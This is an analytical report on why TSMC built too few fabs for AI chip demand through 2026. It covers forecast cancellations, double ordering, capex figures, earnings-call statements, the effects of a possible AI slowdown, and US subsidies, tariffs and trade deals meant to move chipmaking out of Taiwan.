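Chipmakers have often failed to order machines they had told their suppliers to expect. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) followed about 3,000 orders from one of the largest chipmakers to 78 suppliers between 1999 and 2001. The chipmaker gave suppliers forecasts at least two years ahead but usually committed to buying only three to six months before delivery. It placed firm orders for just 53.2% of the machines it had forecast.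 Suppliers that had seen many cancellations delivered later, and the chipmaker cancelled more often on suppliers that had been late. The chip market slumped in 2001, so some of the cancellations must have been honest changes of plan.

Experiences like this make suppliers cautious. *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* examined when one equipment maker started work on each order, and estimated that the company acted as if a cancellation were about twice as costly as a late delivery.

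### Double ordering

In a shortage, even customers who intend to pay have a reason to exaggerate their orders. Suppose three customers need 100 wafers each, but the foundry can make only 240 and divides them in proportion to orders. If all three order what they need, each gets 80. If one orders 150 instead, it gets 103 and the others get 69 each. The others have the same incentive, so they order 150 too. Each customer then gets 80 again, but the foundry has orders for 450 wafers when its customers need 300.

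Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, proved a general version of this result. Perfectly rational buyers who expect rationing will order more than they would if supply were unlimited. Their orders are therefore of little help to a manufacturer planning capacity, and may even be misleading.

Goncalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*, describes how computer companies such as Dell and Compaq placed multiple orders during a shortage of microprocessors in 1995. The best measurement of such behaviour comes from retail and shows a modest effect. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* used detailed records from a supplier and 73 stores, and found that runs on scarce goods increased its measures of order swings by 6 to 19%.

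The market for AI chips has several layers, so there are more points at which companies can place extra orders. A cloud company that wants to fill one data centre might reserve accelerators from Nvidia and AMD and also order chips of its own design. TSMC would then receive wafer orders from all three for the same building.

For the foundry in the example, an order is weaker evidence of future demand the more often customers would place it without needing the chips. Suppose *p* starts at 35% and customers always order when they are going to need the chips. If they also order nine times out of ten when they aren't, a full order book raises *p* only to 37%, and the foundry still doesn't build.

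Lee and colleagues recommended that manufacturers look past orders to final sales. Wei has done something like this. He told analysts in January 2026 that he had spent months talking to TSMC's customers and to their customers. Another remedy is to limit cancellations. In one common type of contract, the buyer can change its first forecast by up to 30% and its second by up to 15%, and the third is binding.

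### Protecting the price

A dominant firm has another reason to hold back, because new capacity can lower the price of everything it already sells. Suppose the foundry has nine units that each earn 10 when demand is high, and adding a tenth would lower the price for all of them to 9.7. Revenue would rise from 90 to 97, so the tenth unit would add only 7, and the foundry would build it only if *p* were above 57%. A newcomer with no existing sales would earn 9.7 from the same unit and would build it if *p* were above 41%.

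*AI for AI* (2026) models the same mechanism in power plants for AI data centres. The owner's best rate of investment can fall while demand is still growing, partly because each new plant lowers the price the owner's existing plants receive.

Restricting output to keep prices up probably doesn't explain much of the shortage at TSMC. A firm doing that would raise prices until demand no longer exceeded supply, but in 2026 TSMC's customers wanted more wafers than it could supply at the prices it was charging. Another fab wouldn't lower those prices until supply had caught up with demand. The wish to keep prices up makes more sense as a motive for the years after that, when excess capacity could weaken TSMC's bargaining position for a long time.

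### Thompson's argument

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, brought several of these ideas together in January 2026. The argument in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* has six steps:

1. Demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and a lack of chips is the main reason.
2. Chips are scarce because TSMC kept its capital spending roughly flat from 2022 to 2024, and new spending takes years to produce chips.
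3. TSMC's caution is rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital costs, which stay the same when demand falls.
4. The caution has a price, and the big cloud companies pay it in lost revenue. They find it hard to see, because no one goes bankrupt over sales they never made.
5. When these companies ask TSMC to build more, they are asking it to take back a risk it has already declined.
6. Only the fear of losing business to Samsung or Intel would make TSMC take more risk. The rivals' own fabs would add to supply as well.

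Thompson concludes that TSMC's customers should spend whatever it takes to make Samsung or Intel a real alternative. He thinks this is also the most likely way for production to spread beyond Taiwan, since companies that won't pay to insure against a war may pay to end a shortage. But he admits that each customer has good reasons to stay with TSMC. The chip is a small part of a system's cost, so a cheaper foundry saves little, while a bad manufacturing process can ruin a product. The first company to try another foundry takes that risk alone, though other customers would also benefit if the foundry succeeded.

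The evidence for the first step comes largely from the cloud companies' own earnings calls. The companies have a motive to say demand exceeds supply, because that reassures investors about their spending. The fourth step holds up well. In the worked example, the foundry avoids an expected loss of 0.5 and its customers give up an expected gain of 17.5. Thompson's term, "offloading" risk, is slightly imprecise here, because the customers' loss is different from the one the foundry avoids and 35 times as large. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also treats underinvestment as a serious danger that commentators often overlook.

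The last step is the weakest. By July 2026 TSMC had raised its spending plan for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, according to *FinanceHarness* (2026), and no rival had forced it to. It more likely did so because it had grown more confident in demand. Thompson could fairly reply that a foundry isn't taking more risk if it builds more because *p* has gone up.

Competition doesn't guarantee ample supply either. Three companies compete to make HBM, which was also scarce in 2026. A new Intel fab would make TSMC less likely to fill its own next one, so TSMC might respond by building less. But there is some historical support for Thompson. Irwin and Klenow cite trade association figures showing that chipmakers used only 43 to 78% of their wafer capacity between 1978 and 1992, when many firms were competing. Customers can usually get chips from an industry with that much spare capacity,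 though its owners have to pay for the idle machines.

### Paying TSMC to build

If customers stand to gain 17.5 from a fab that TSMC rejects because it would lose 0.5, they could pay TSMC to build it. The payment would be larger if TSMC could wait for news, but still modest. With two years of construction and *p* at 35%, waiting is worth 3.5 and ordering ahead loses 2.5, so TSMC would want 6 over the five years, while its customers would gain 35 from having the chips two years earlier.

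A prepayment works only if the customer loses the money when it doesn't buy. A refundable deposit is a loan, which TSMC hardly needs. *FinanceHarness* puts its gross margin at 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Customers may also be tempted to let others pay. If fifty equal customers shared the benefit, each would gain 0.35, so none would pay 0.5 alone. This problem is smaller for AI chips because a handful of companies buy nearly all of them, and a contract can reserve the new wafers for whoever paid.

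With a guaranteed purchase, the customer pays for capacity even if it doesn't need it. If the chance of high demand is 35%, a guarantee of just over 0.77 in the low-demand case is enough to make TSMC build, and its expected cost to the customer is about 0.5. It also discourages double ordering, because a guarantee is expensive for anyone who doesn't expect to use the chips. But the payment falls due in a slump, when some customers may not honour it. If TSMC thinks they would honour only half of these guarantees, it has to ask for 1.54. A guarantee from Microsoft is therefore worth much more than one from a start-up that depends on its next round of funding.

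Customers could also own the fab and hire TSMC to run it. They would then bear the loss but also receive most of the gain, so they might build at probabilities far below 40%. TSMC has been in talks about a similar arrangement, in which it would run capacity at Terafab, the Tesla and SpaceX project. TSMC might still refuse, because it has a limited number of engineers who can start up a new fab, and because in a slump the owner would want its fab kept full while TSMC's own fabs stood idle.

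So Thompson goes too far in saying that only competition would work. If firm commitments on this scale stay rare, TSMC may not want them, in which case a credible rival would help customers bargain. Customers may also be less sure of their forecasts than they sound. A company that complains of losing billions because it can't get enough chips, but won't sign a binding five-year order, probably doubts its own forecasts.

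### Was the caution sound?

The shortage doesn't prove that TSMC made a mistake. If high demand looked 35% likely in 2023, not building was the right decision for its shareholders, even though it left about a one-in-three chance of a shortage. The outcome alone can't show whether 35% was a reasonable estimate at the time.

There were still serious arguments for caution in 2026. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that planned AI capacity will cover its costs only if the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, roughly doubles every year for four years. Use by AI agents was growing faster than that, but this growth can stop, and the techniques that let models do the same work with less hardware will remain available. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares data centres with the fibre-optic networks that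 telecom companies overbuilt in the early 2000s. Those networks eventually became useful, but their financing and timing were often wrong.

Because a foundry sells only new chips, it is more exposed to such a slowdown than the owner of a data centre. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips grows by 50% a year and owners replace a fifth of it annually. Deliveries equal 70% of the stock. If growth stops, they drop to 20%, a fall of more than two-thirds. TSMC would have idle fabs even though its customers' data centres were still full.

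## Company records: how expectations of AI demand have moved fab spending

TSMC's caution shows in its accounts. Its capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on fabs, machines and other long-lived assets, fell in 2023 and slipped again in 2024, the first two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the same two years, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta raised their combined capex from about $150 billion to about $230 billion. These four are the largest hyperscalers, companies that run cloud computing on a huge scale, and they buy a large share of the world's accelerators.

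### Capex since 2020

| Year | TSMC's capex ($ billion) | As a share of TSMC's revenue | Four hyperscalers' capex ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17 | 38% | about 95 |
| 2021 | 30 | 53% | about 130 |
| 2022 | 36 | 48% | about 150 |
| 2023 | 30 | 44% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 30 | 33% | about 230 |
| 2025 | 41 | 34% | about 410 |
| 2026 (plans) | 60–64 | about 35% | about 740 |

TSMC's figures come from its own reports. The hyperscaler totals up to 2024 are rounded sums from the four companies' accounts. Tom's Hardware gave the 2025 figure in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The last row is the sum of the plans Fortune reported in October 2026 in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Companies treat leases differently, so a total could be off by a tenth. Amazon's spending also includes warehouses.

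In 2022 TSMC spent $24 for every $100 the hyperscalers spent, and in 2026 it plans to spend about $8 for every $100. The fall overstates how far chipmaking has lagged, because most of the hyperscalers' money goes to buildings, power equipment, memory and chip designers' profits, and memory has become much more expensive.

TSMC has spent a smaller share of its revenue on capex during the AI boom than it did before. In 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, it told investors to expect $100 billion of capex over three years and spent about $97 billion. If it spent the same share of revenue in 2026 as in 2021, its budget would be about $93 billion. The comparison is slightly unfair because TSMC now earns more per wafer, so a given amount of capacity costs it a smaller share of revenue.

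The 2026 figure is also still a plan. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach its planned range, it would have to spend between $19 billion and $23 billion in the fourth quarter, well above the $15.7 billion it spent in the second. If suppliers deliver machines late, the total could fall below $60 billion even if TSMC's expectations of AI demand haven't changed.

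### From spending to chips

Wei told analysts in January 2026 that TSMC's spending that year would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The spending was meant to increase supply in 2028 and 2029. On that timeline, the accelerators that hyperscalers are buying in 2026 come largely from fabs that TSMC paid for around 2023 and 2024, when the same four companies were spending less than a third as much.

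Machines installed in a finished building add output sooner. TSMC's second Arizona fab still lacked its machines in January 2026 and is due to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Spending on machines can therefore produce chips in a year to a year and a half, provided there is an empty clean room to put them in. In April a JPMorgan analyst suggested that clean rooms had become a constraint, and Wei replied that TSMC was speeding up work on them as well as buying machines. A few spare buildings in 2024 would probably have increased supply in 2026 more than anything TSMC could buy in 2026.

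A dollar of capex also buys less capacity than it used to. Huang said in January that each thousand wafers of monthly capacity costs substantially more for N2 than for N3, and will cost still more for A14, the node TSMC plans for 2028. The $30 billion TSMC spent in 2024 therefore probably bought less capacity than the $30 billion it spent in 2021. For the same reason, the 2026 jump in spending will add fewer wafers than its size suggests.

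TSMC still grew much faster than it had expected. It forecast revenue growth for 2026 of close to 30% in January, above 30% in April, slightly above 40% in July and 44% in October. The last forecast implies about $17 billion more revenue than the first. Managers attribute the difference to higher output from existing fabs and to conversions between nodes, and a shift towards more expensive chips probably helped too. New fabs can't explain much of it, given the delays.

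### How TSMC judges demand

When an analyst asked in January about demand and the danger of a bubble, Wei said, "I'm also very nervous about it." He explained that careless spending on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC, so he had questioned the cloud companies himself. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He checked their finances and concluded that they were very rich. He also said that AI had raised productivity in TSMC's own fabs by 1 or 2%.

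Wei also asked the cloud companies about electricity. They answered that they had started working on power supplies five or six years earlier, and that he should concentrate on chips because TSMC was the bottleneck. TSMC still looked into supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling equipment. The cloud companies had an interest in telling Wei to concentrate on chips, since they would benefit from a glut.

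In July Wei said he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He thinks chief executives have to be aggressive and that their forecasts reflect this. Suppose data centres will need 100 accelerators, and four chip designers each sincerely expect to supply 40. Together they would ask the foundry for 160, and it would build far too much if it believed them all, even though nobody had lied or placed a double order. TSMC therefore has to discount its customers' forecasts, and it doesn't publish by how much.

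By July TSMC was tracking the construction of AI data centres, including their locations and racks, to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage. In October it had teams in the United States inspecting building work and power supplies, and Wei was happy with what they found, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). Construction is harder to fake than a forecast, but it is mostly evidence about demand over the next year or two. A fab that TSMC starts in late 2026 will sell its first chips around 2029, and construction hasn't begun on many of the data centres that would use them.

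TSMC's expansion of N3 is better evidence of what its managers believe than anything they have told analysts. Wei said in April that TSMC historically stopped adding capacity to a node once it reached its target, which makes sense if customers soon move to the next node. N3 had been in production since late 2022, and in January TSMC was still talking only about converting N5 machines to N3. Three months later it was planning three new N3 fabs, and in October it added a fourth.

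The fabs opening in 2028 will lose money if customers abandon N3 as quickly as they left earlier nodes. But Wei said in January that newer nodes keep attracting second and third waves of customers, so revenue no longer falls after the first few years. A UBS analyst put the peak in the fourth or fifth year of production, compared with the second or third in the past.

### What earnings calls can't settle

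It is harder to show that expectations about AI caused the increase in spending, because managers choose what to tell investors and usually explain a decision after making it. In July Wei said TSMC had raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion because demand kept growing, customers were pressing for capacity, and machines had become more expensive. He didn't say how much of the increase was due to demand and how much to prices. If prices were 5% higher than TSMC had assumed in January, that would account for $2.7 billion of the extra $8 billion.

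His remarks about competition don't fit together well either. In April he said TSMC based its capacity plans on customers' demand, not on competitors. In July he said it considered the competition every time it thought about business. In October, according to 张, he said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. It is therefore unclear whether rivals influence the budget, which matters for Thompson's argument that only competition would make TSMC take more risk.

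TSMC might simply spend about a third of its revenue on capex, a much simpler rule that would also fit the recent figures. Revenue and expected AI demand rose together from 2024 to 2026, so spending in those years doesn't show whether TSMC was following this rule or responding carefully to forecasts. The best test is 2023, when the two moved in opposite directions. TSMC's revenue fell by about 9% as phone and computer makers cut their orders, while interest in AI soared. TSMC reduced its capex by about 16% that year.

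On its July 2023 earnings call, TSMC put AI processors at about 6% of revenue and expected them to reach the low teens in five years. AI accelerators reached the high teens as a percentage of revenue in 2025. Managers had expected the growth but badly underestimated its speed, and in the meantime the slump in phones and computers affected the budget more. Their expectations of AI demand seem to have affected TSMC's total spending only once AI had become a large part of its sales.

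### Shareholders and analysts

Customers and managers became more confident during 2026, but shareholders did not always share their confidence. On 16 July TSMC announced record earnings, a bigger budget and another $100 billion for Arizona, but its shares fell. Semafor's *Markets sink on global selloff in chip stocks* linked the fall to high valuations and doubts about whether AI spending could last. AI chip shares were still falling the next day, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026).

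In October TSMC left its capital spending budget unchanged and raised its revenue forecast, and its shares fell. Asianet Newsable's *TSM Stock Still Caught In AI Chip Rout Despite Record Q3 Profit* reported that they had already lost 11.5% over the previous seven trading days, after Broadcom's chief executive compared AI investment to casino gambling. South Korea's main share index dropped 7.5% on the day of TSMC's results.

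The July fall in TSMC's shares doesn't show that shareholders opposed higher capex. The shares also fell in October, when there was no increase, and the whole sector was falling both times. To isolate shareholders' opinion of a capex decision, one would have to compare TSMC with other chip companies in the minutes after the announcement. Even then, the difference could reflect TSMC's earnings and forecasts, which came out at almost the same time.

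Some of the October coverage also made TSMC sound more worried than it was. onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026) contrasted Wei's cautious planning for 2027 with ASML's optimism. Wei's caution concerned consumer electronics, where expensive components and an uncertain economy were hurting demand. He had described "prudent" planning in almost the same words on each of the year's three earlier calls, including the two on which TSMC raised its budget. Gary Tan, a fund manager at Allspring Global Investments, interpreted the outlook as an attempt to manage expectations. In late November, TSMC repeated that its advanced capacity could not meet demand, as NOWnews reported in *AI市場雜音不斷！台積電信心喊話* (2026).

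Analysts at banks and brokers, who advise shareholders but don't bear the losses, mostly wanted TSMC to build more. On the July call, one said it was essential for TSMC to show determination, and another warned that a long shortage was undesirable for a market leader. Their spending forecasts rose accordingly. In October, the average estimate of TSMC's 2027 capex in Bloomberg's survey was $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, as 张 reported. TSMC said it was too early to give a number. If the Bloomberg average proved right, TSMC would spend $137 billion across 2026 and 2027, compared with $101 billion in the previous three years combined.

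Huang said in April that if TSMC did its job right, revenue would keep growing faster than capex. For that to remain true in 2027, revenue would have to grow by more than 21% if capex matches the Bloomberg average forecast, and by more than 45% if it matches the UBS forecast. In January TSMC had projected average revenue growth approaching 25% a year from 2024 to 2029. UBS must therefore expect revenue to grow much faster than that in 2027, or expect capex to start growing faster than revenue.

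TSMC has so far had enough cash both to expand and to pay dividends, though shareholders could in theory press it to pay out more and build less. In the third quarter of 2026, it generated about NT$920 billion from operations and spent NT$443 billion on capex and NT$156 billion on dividends, which left roughly US$10 billion. Dividends per share are rising by a third in 2026, and Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)* judged that TSMC could comfortably pay for its expansion from its own funds. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for the shortage of fabs.

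Margins are a more likely source of conflict. TSMC expects its foreign fabs to take three to four percentage points off its gross margin over the next several years, and starting up N2 has a similar temporary effect. The margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, still far above the 56% that TSMC promises as a long-term minimum. In a slump, idle fabs would bring it much closer to that minimum. Shareholders who accept the building programme today might then demand cuts, just when spending would be most useful for the next boom.

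### ASML, the memory makers and Sam Altman

ASML planned for growth earlier than TSMC did, but in 2025 its customers bought only about half as many EUV machines as it had planned capacity to build. By July 2026 it was expanding again, and an analyst asked Wei whether rivals might take the additional machines planned for 2028. In October, according to onvista, ASML described its order books for 2028 as well filled, and some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

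Orders this far ahead are useful evidence because they come from many chipmakers and show more commitment than public statements do. But ASML also sells to memory makers, so we can't tell from a full order book how many machines will go to fabs that make processors. Chipmakers have also often failed to order machines they had forecast, so requests for 2030 deserve some scepticism.

The memory makers reacted to the slump of 2022 and 2023 much more sharply than TSMC. SK Hynix announced in October 2022 that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and Micron cut capex from about $12 billion in its 2022 financial year to less than $8 billion in the next. Standard memory chips are interchangeable, so prices collapse when there are too many. TSMC makes chips to each customer's design and has more control over its prices.

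When demand came back, the companies that had cut deepest earned very high profits. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reported that Samsung forecast a third-quarter operating profit more than 780% higher than a year earlier, yet its shares fell because investors had hoped for even more. Such margins give memory makers a strong reason to expand. They also attract newcomers such as China's CXMT, which investors had begun to fear by October. Newcomers are less of a threat to TSMC, because its customers would have to redesign their chips to leave.

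The best-known disagreement about how many fabs AI would need was between TSMC and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that Altman was seeking as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand the world's chipmaking. The higher figure was more than 230 times TSMC's capital spending that year. In September the New York Times reported that Altman had talked to TSMC about 36 new fabs and that its executives had considered the idea absurd. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, had already said in public that Altman was too aggressive for him to believe.

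By October 2026 TSMC was building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Altman's view that TSMC should expand much faster than it was in 2024 was closer to the truth than the view implied by the company's own budget, although his sum still looks far-fetched and would have paid for more than fabs.

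### If AI spending slowed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on leading AI companies to slow down improvements in their models' capabilities. He wanted more time to test models and make them safe, but stressed that he didn't want training to stop. Altman and Elon Musk backed him. When trading resumed, SK Hynix fell by more than 5%, AMD and Intel by more than 4% and Samsung by 3.8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown*.

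Many people in the market thought calls to slow AI development would have little effect on chip demand. Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) cited the research firm Bernstein, which said that a slowdown would not be a pause and that inference, running finished models for users, now accounts for more demand than training. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) quoted an investment strategist who argued that a slower pace could even help companies earn money from what they had already built. Chip industry sources quoted in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026) expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, partly disagreed, telling AFP that chipmakers would quickly feel the effect if the biggest buyers began to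 pace their spending.

A month after Amodei's call, TSMC confirmed its budget and announced the additional N3 fab in Tainan. This is only weak evidence that a slowdown wouldn't affect fab spending, because most of the 2026 money was probably already committed and TSMC may not have expected the labs to do what they said.

The effect would depend heavily on what the labs agreed to do. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the stock of AI chips grows by 50% a year, with a fifth replaced annually, and that 40% of computing power goes to training and research and 60% to inference. These figures are invented for illustration.

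| Terms of the slowdown | New chips wanted in the first year |
|---|---|
| No slowdown | 70 |
| Training stops growing | 50 |
| Training stops growing and growth in inference halves | 35 |
| Labs halve training and use the freed chips for inference | 30 |

In the second case, inference keeps demand fairly high, which fits Bernstein's argument. The third could follow if users lost interest because models were improving more slowly. In the last case, inference grows as fast as before, but the labs already own many of the chips it needs. They can reassign those chips only once, so demand would recover to 67 the following year if inference kept growing at 50%.

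TSMC's backlog of unfilled orders would offset part of any fall in demand. A Deutsche Bank analyst said in July that investors assumed demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30 to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei gave no number but called the gap very big. If the figure were 40%, fabs in the example could make only 50 of the 70 units that buyers wanted. If training then stopped growing, the backlog would disappear but no fab would be idle, while in the last case two-fifths of the capacity would have no orders. The backlog would offset less of the fall if it included duplicate orders, which customers would cancel as soon as chips became easier to get.

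A fall in spending caused by tighter credit would probably be worse for TSMC than a safety agreement among labs, because it would reduce both training and inference, whereas an agreement might leave inference alone. According to onvista, the consultancy Gartner estimated that projects worth $3.5 trillion were at risk of write-downs and that 80% of "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in running AI data centres, would face collapse or a takeover in the coming years. New owners could buy their accelerators cheaply and keep them running, so they would need fewer new ones.

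If demand fell, TSMC would probably still open the fabs it plans for 2027, because it would already have paid for most of the buildings and machines. Later projects are easier to delay. Wei said in July that the schedule for TSMC's $265 billion programme in Arizona depended on the market, and he gave no firm dates for the latest $100 billion. Huang refused to give a three-year capex figure like the one TSMC published in 2021. The company can therefore postpone much of its announced investment without formally cancelling anything.

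TSMC's decisions about building fabs would depend more on how long it expected a slowdown to last than on how deep it was. A fab takes two to three years to build, so a one-year pause that began in early 2027 would end before a fab started at the same time could make its first chip, and TSMC would have little reason to stop building. An agreement to slow down with no end date could lead it to postpone fabs even if the labs were still buying as many chips as before. If TSMC stopped work in 2027 on fabs due in 2029, and the labs returned to full speed in 2028, the missing chips might not arrive until 2030 or 2031.

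## Subsidies, tariffs and trade deals: what has moved fabs out of Taiwan

Strong demand gives TSMC a reason to build more fabs, but not to build them abroad, where its costs are higher. The main advantage of a foreign fab is that it could keep running if Taiwan were cut off. Chip buyers have been reluctant to pay for that protection, so governments have tried subsidies, tariffs and trade deals.

### Why chip buyers don't insure themselves

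Suppose a company buys $10 billion of wafers a year in Taiwan. Moving a quarter of its orders to American fabs that charge 25% more would cost it $625 million a year. If the chance of a cut-off is 2% a year, the move is worthwhile only if having those wafers during one would be worth more than $31 billion to the company.

Making chips in America might well be worth the extra cost to a company, since it would have chips to sell if supply from Taiwan were cut off and its competitors had almost none. But the company bears that cost every quarter, and the cut-off may never come. Meanwhile, competitors that stay in Taiwan can charge less and take some of its customers. If a cut-off did come, the government might claim the American wafers for the armed forces or divide them among several companies. Much of the benefit would also go to people who did not pay for it, such as hospital patients and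 phone users.

Executives may expect little blame for a disaster that hits the whole industry. In Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation from February 2026, Bill Wiseman of the consultancy McKinsey said executives tell themselves that if they are in trouble, everyone else is too, so they do nothing.

The higher price of American wafers is a weaker reason for AI companies to avoid them than for most buyers. Akimitsu points out that a price rise far up the supply chain barely changes the cost of the final product, because the input is a small part of that cost. If wafers make up 5% of an accelerator's price, a 25% premium on wafers adds 1.25% to that price. AI companies probably have better reasons to hesitate, including the older technology in American fabs and the lack of packaging in the United States.

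### How companies responded to the warnings

US officials gave chip executives a classified briefing in the autumn of 2021 on what a blockade or invasion of Taiwan would do to chip supplies. According to Mickle, the executives were sceptical because they had seen much of the information in the press and doubted that China's leader, Xi Jinping, would do so much damage to his own economy. Russia's invasion of Ukraine a few months later weakened the argument about Xi, and the US industry association then commissioned a confidential study of the possible losses.

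At a briefing in July 2023, the heads of the CIA and of US national intelligence warned the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. Apple's Tim Cook told officials afterwards that he slept "with one eye open". But six people close to the industry told Mickle that the companies placed no significant new orders for American-made chips.

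Some of this reluctance was reasonable even for a company that believed the warnings. American-made chips cost over 25% more and were a generation behind Taiwan's, and the industry doubted that Intel or Samsung could catch up with TSMC. Apple, Nvidia and others had also promised to buy enough chips to justify three TSMC fabs in Arizona, though not the three more that TSMC hoped to add. Much of the account comes from unnamed sources, and any former officials among them have an interest in showing that they gave good advice.

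Elon Musk is the clearest example of a buyer who paid to protect against losing chip supply from Taiwan. In July 2025 Tesla became the first customer of Samsung's new site in Taylor, Texas. Three people familiar with the deal told Mickle that Musk pursued it because he was worried about an attack on Taiwan. He is freer than most chief executives to spend shareholders' money guarding against a danger that may never happen.

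### Grants and tax credits

The CHIPS Act, which Joe Biden signed in August 2022, provided about $50 billion for chip factories and related investment. TSMC's award became final in November 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. It consisted of up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in federal loans. The grants were about a tenth of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to spend on three Arizona fabs.

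Intel and Samsung received grants under the same law, with much worse results. Grants can reduce the cost of a fab, but they don't create demand for its chips. Both companies' contracts required them to find customers, among other things, and when they couldn't, the government cut their grants by a combined $2.3 billion. In 2025 Intel postponed the first fab at its planned Ohio site to 2030 or later.

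Other projects have been slow to get money. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* lists 12 companies with preliminary agreements for 18 projects. As of June 2026, public records didn't show whether any of them had received a final award.

The Act also created a tax credit worth 25% of qualifying investment in chip factories. In July 2025, Congress raised the credit to 35% for plants that enter service from 2026. If 80% of TSMC's original $65 billion qualified, the credit would be worth $13 billion at the old rate and $18 billion at the new one. Even the smaller amount is about twice the grant. A company that builds gets the credit without negotiating or proving that it has customers.

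It is hard to tell how many fabs the credit has led to, because every eligible company can claim it and there is no comparable group without it. It may have affected the timing of construction, since the 2025 law kept a rule that construction must begin by the end of 2026, and TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

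### Tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

Donald Trump preferred tariffs to subsidies. In January 2025 Howard Lutnick, his choice for commerce secretary, asked Wei either to invest in Intel and run its factories or to build more TSMC fabs in the United States. Trump meanwhile told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he planned to put tariffs on chips. Mickle reports that Wei and Huang responded by agreeing that Nvidia would buy more chips from Arizona, which would allow TSMC to build more fabs there.

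TSMC announced a further $100 billion investment in Arizona in March 2025. Trump said its chips would have faced a 25% tariff if it had made them in Taiwan, and Lutnick credited tariffs for the announcement, according to CBS News.

In theory, a tariff can solve part of the insurance problem because it applies to every importer. A company that buys American wafers no longer falls behind its rivals if they have to buy them too. In September 2025 Lutnick told chip executives he wanted them to buy half their chips from American plants or pay a 100% tariff. The tariff Trump imposed in January 2026 was much narrower, covering certain advanced AI chips at 25% and exempting those for American data centres. A broad tariff would have made computing power more expensive for American AI companies years before American fabs could supply them.

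The United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement the same month. Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide them with $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The United States agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%.

The agreement also lets chipmakers that build fabs in the United States import some chips without paying the chip tariff. While a fab is under construction, the company can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity tariff-free. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. For a fab that will process 30,000 wafers a month, the allowance is 75,000 wafers' worth of chips during construction and 45,000 afterwards. A company that depends on the allowance therefore has a reason to keep starting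 new fabs, but the allowance is worth little as long as the tariff covers few chips.

Some of the announced investment totals overlap. Tom's Hardware noted that the agreement's $250 billion total already included the $100 billion TSMC had pledged in March 2025. TSMC announced another $100 billion in July 2026, which NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, described as a result of the agreement. If that also counts towards the $250 billion, the three announcements represent only $250 billion of investment, although their figures add up to $450 billion. At the December groundbreaking, Trump spoke of $365 billion for Arizona, and TSMC had to explain that the figure was still $265 billion.

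American targets are just as unclear. Mickle describes Lutnick's goal as having 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing in the United States. The Stimson Center describes it as meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic fabs by the end of Trump's term, in January 2029. Taiwan has said that shifting 40% of its capacity is impossible.

Even the easier version looks unattainable for the newest nodes. The earlier estimate for the end of 2028 puts 30,000 of TSMC's 420,000 monthly N3 and N2 wafers in Arizona. If American customers want 60% of the total, Arizona could meet about 12% of their demand. According to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, Lutnick said in December 2026 that the current share for cutting-edge chips was below 2% and would reach 40% and then 50%.

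### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 Intel gave the US government about 10% of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion that it already expected to receive under the CHIPS Act. The deal freed Intel from having to meet financial benchmarks. Nvidia then invested $5 billion in Intel, and Apple's engineers began evaluating Intel's manufacturing.

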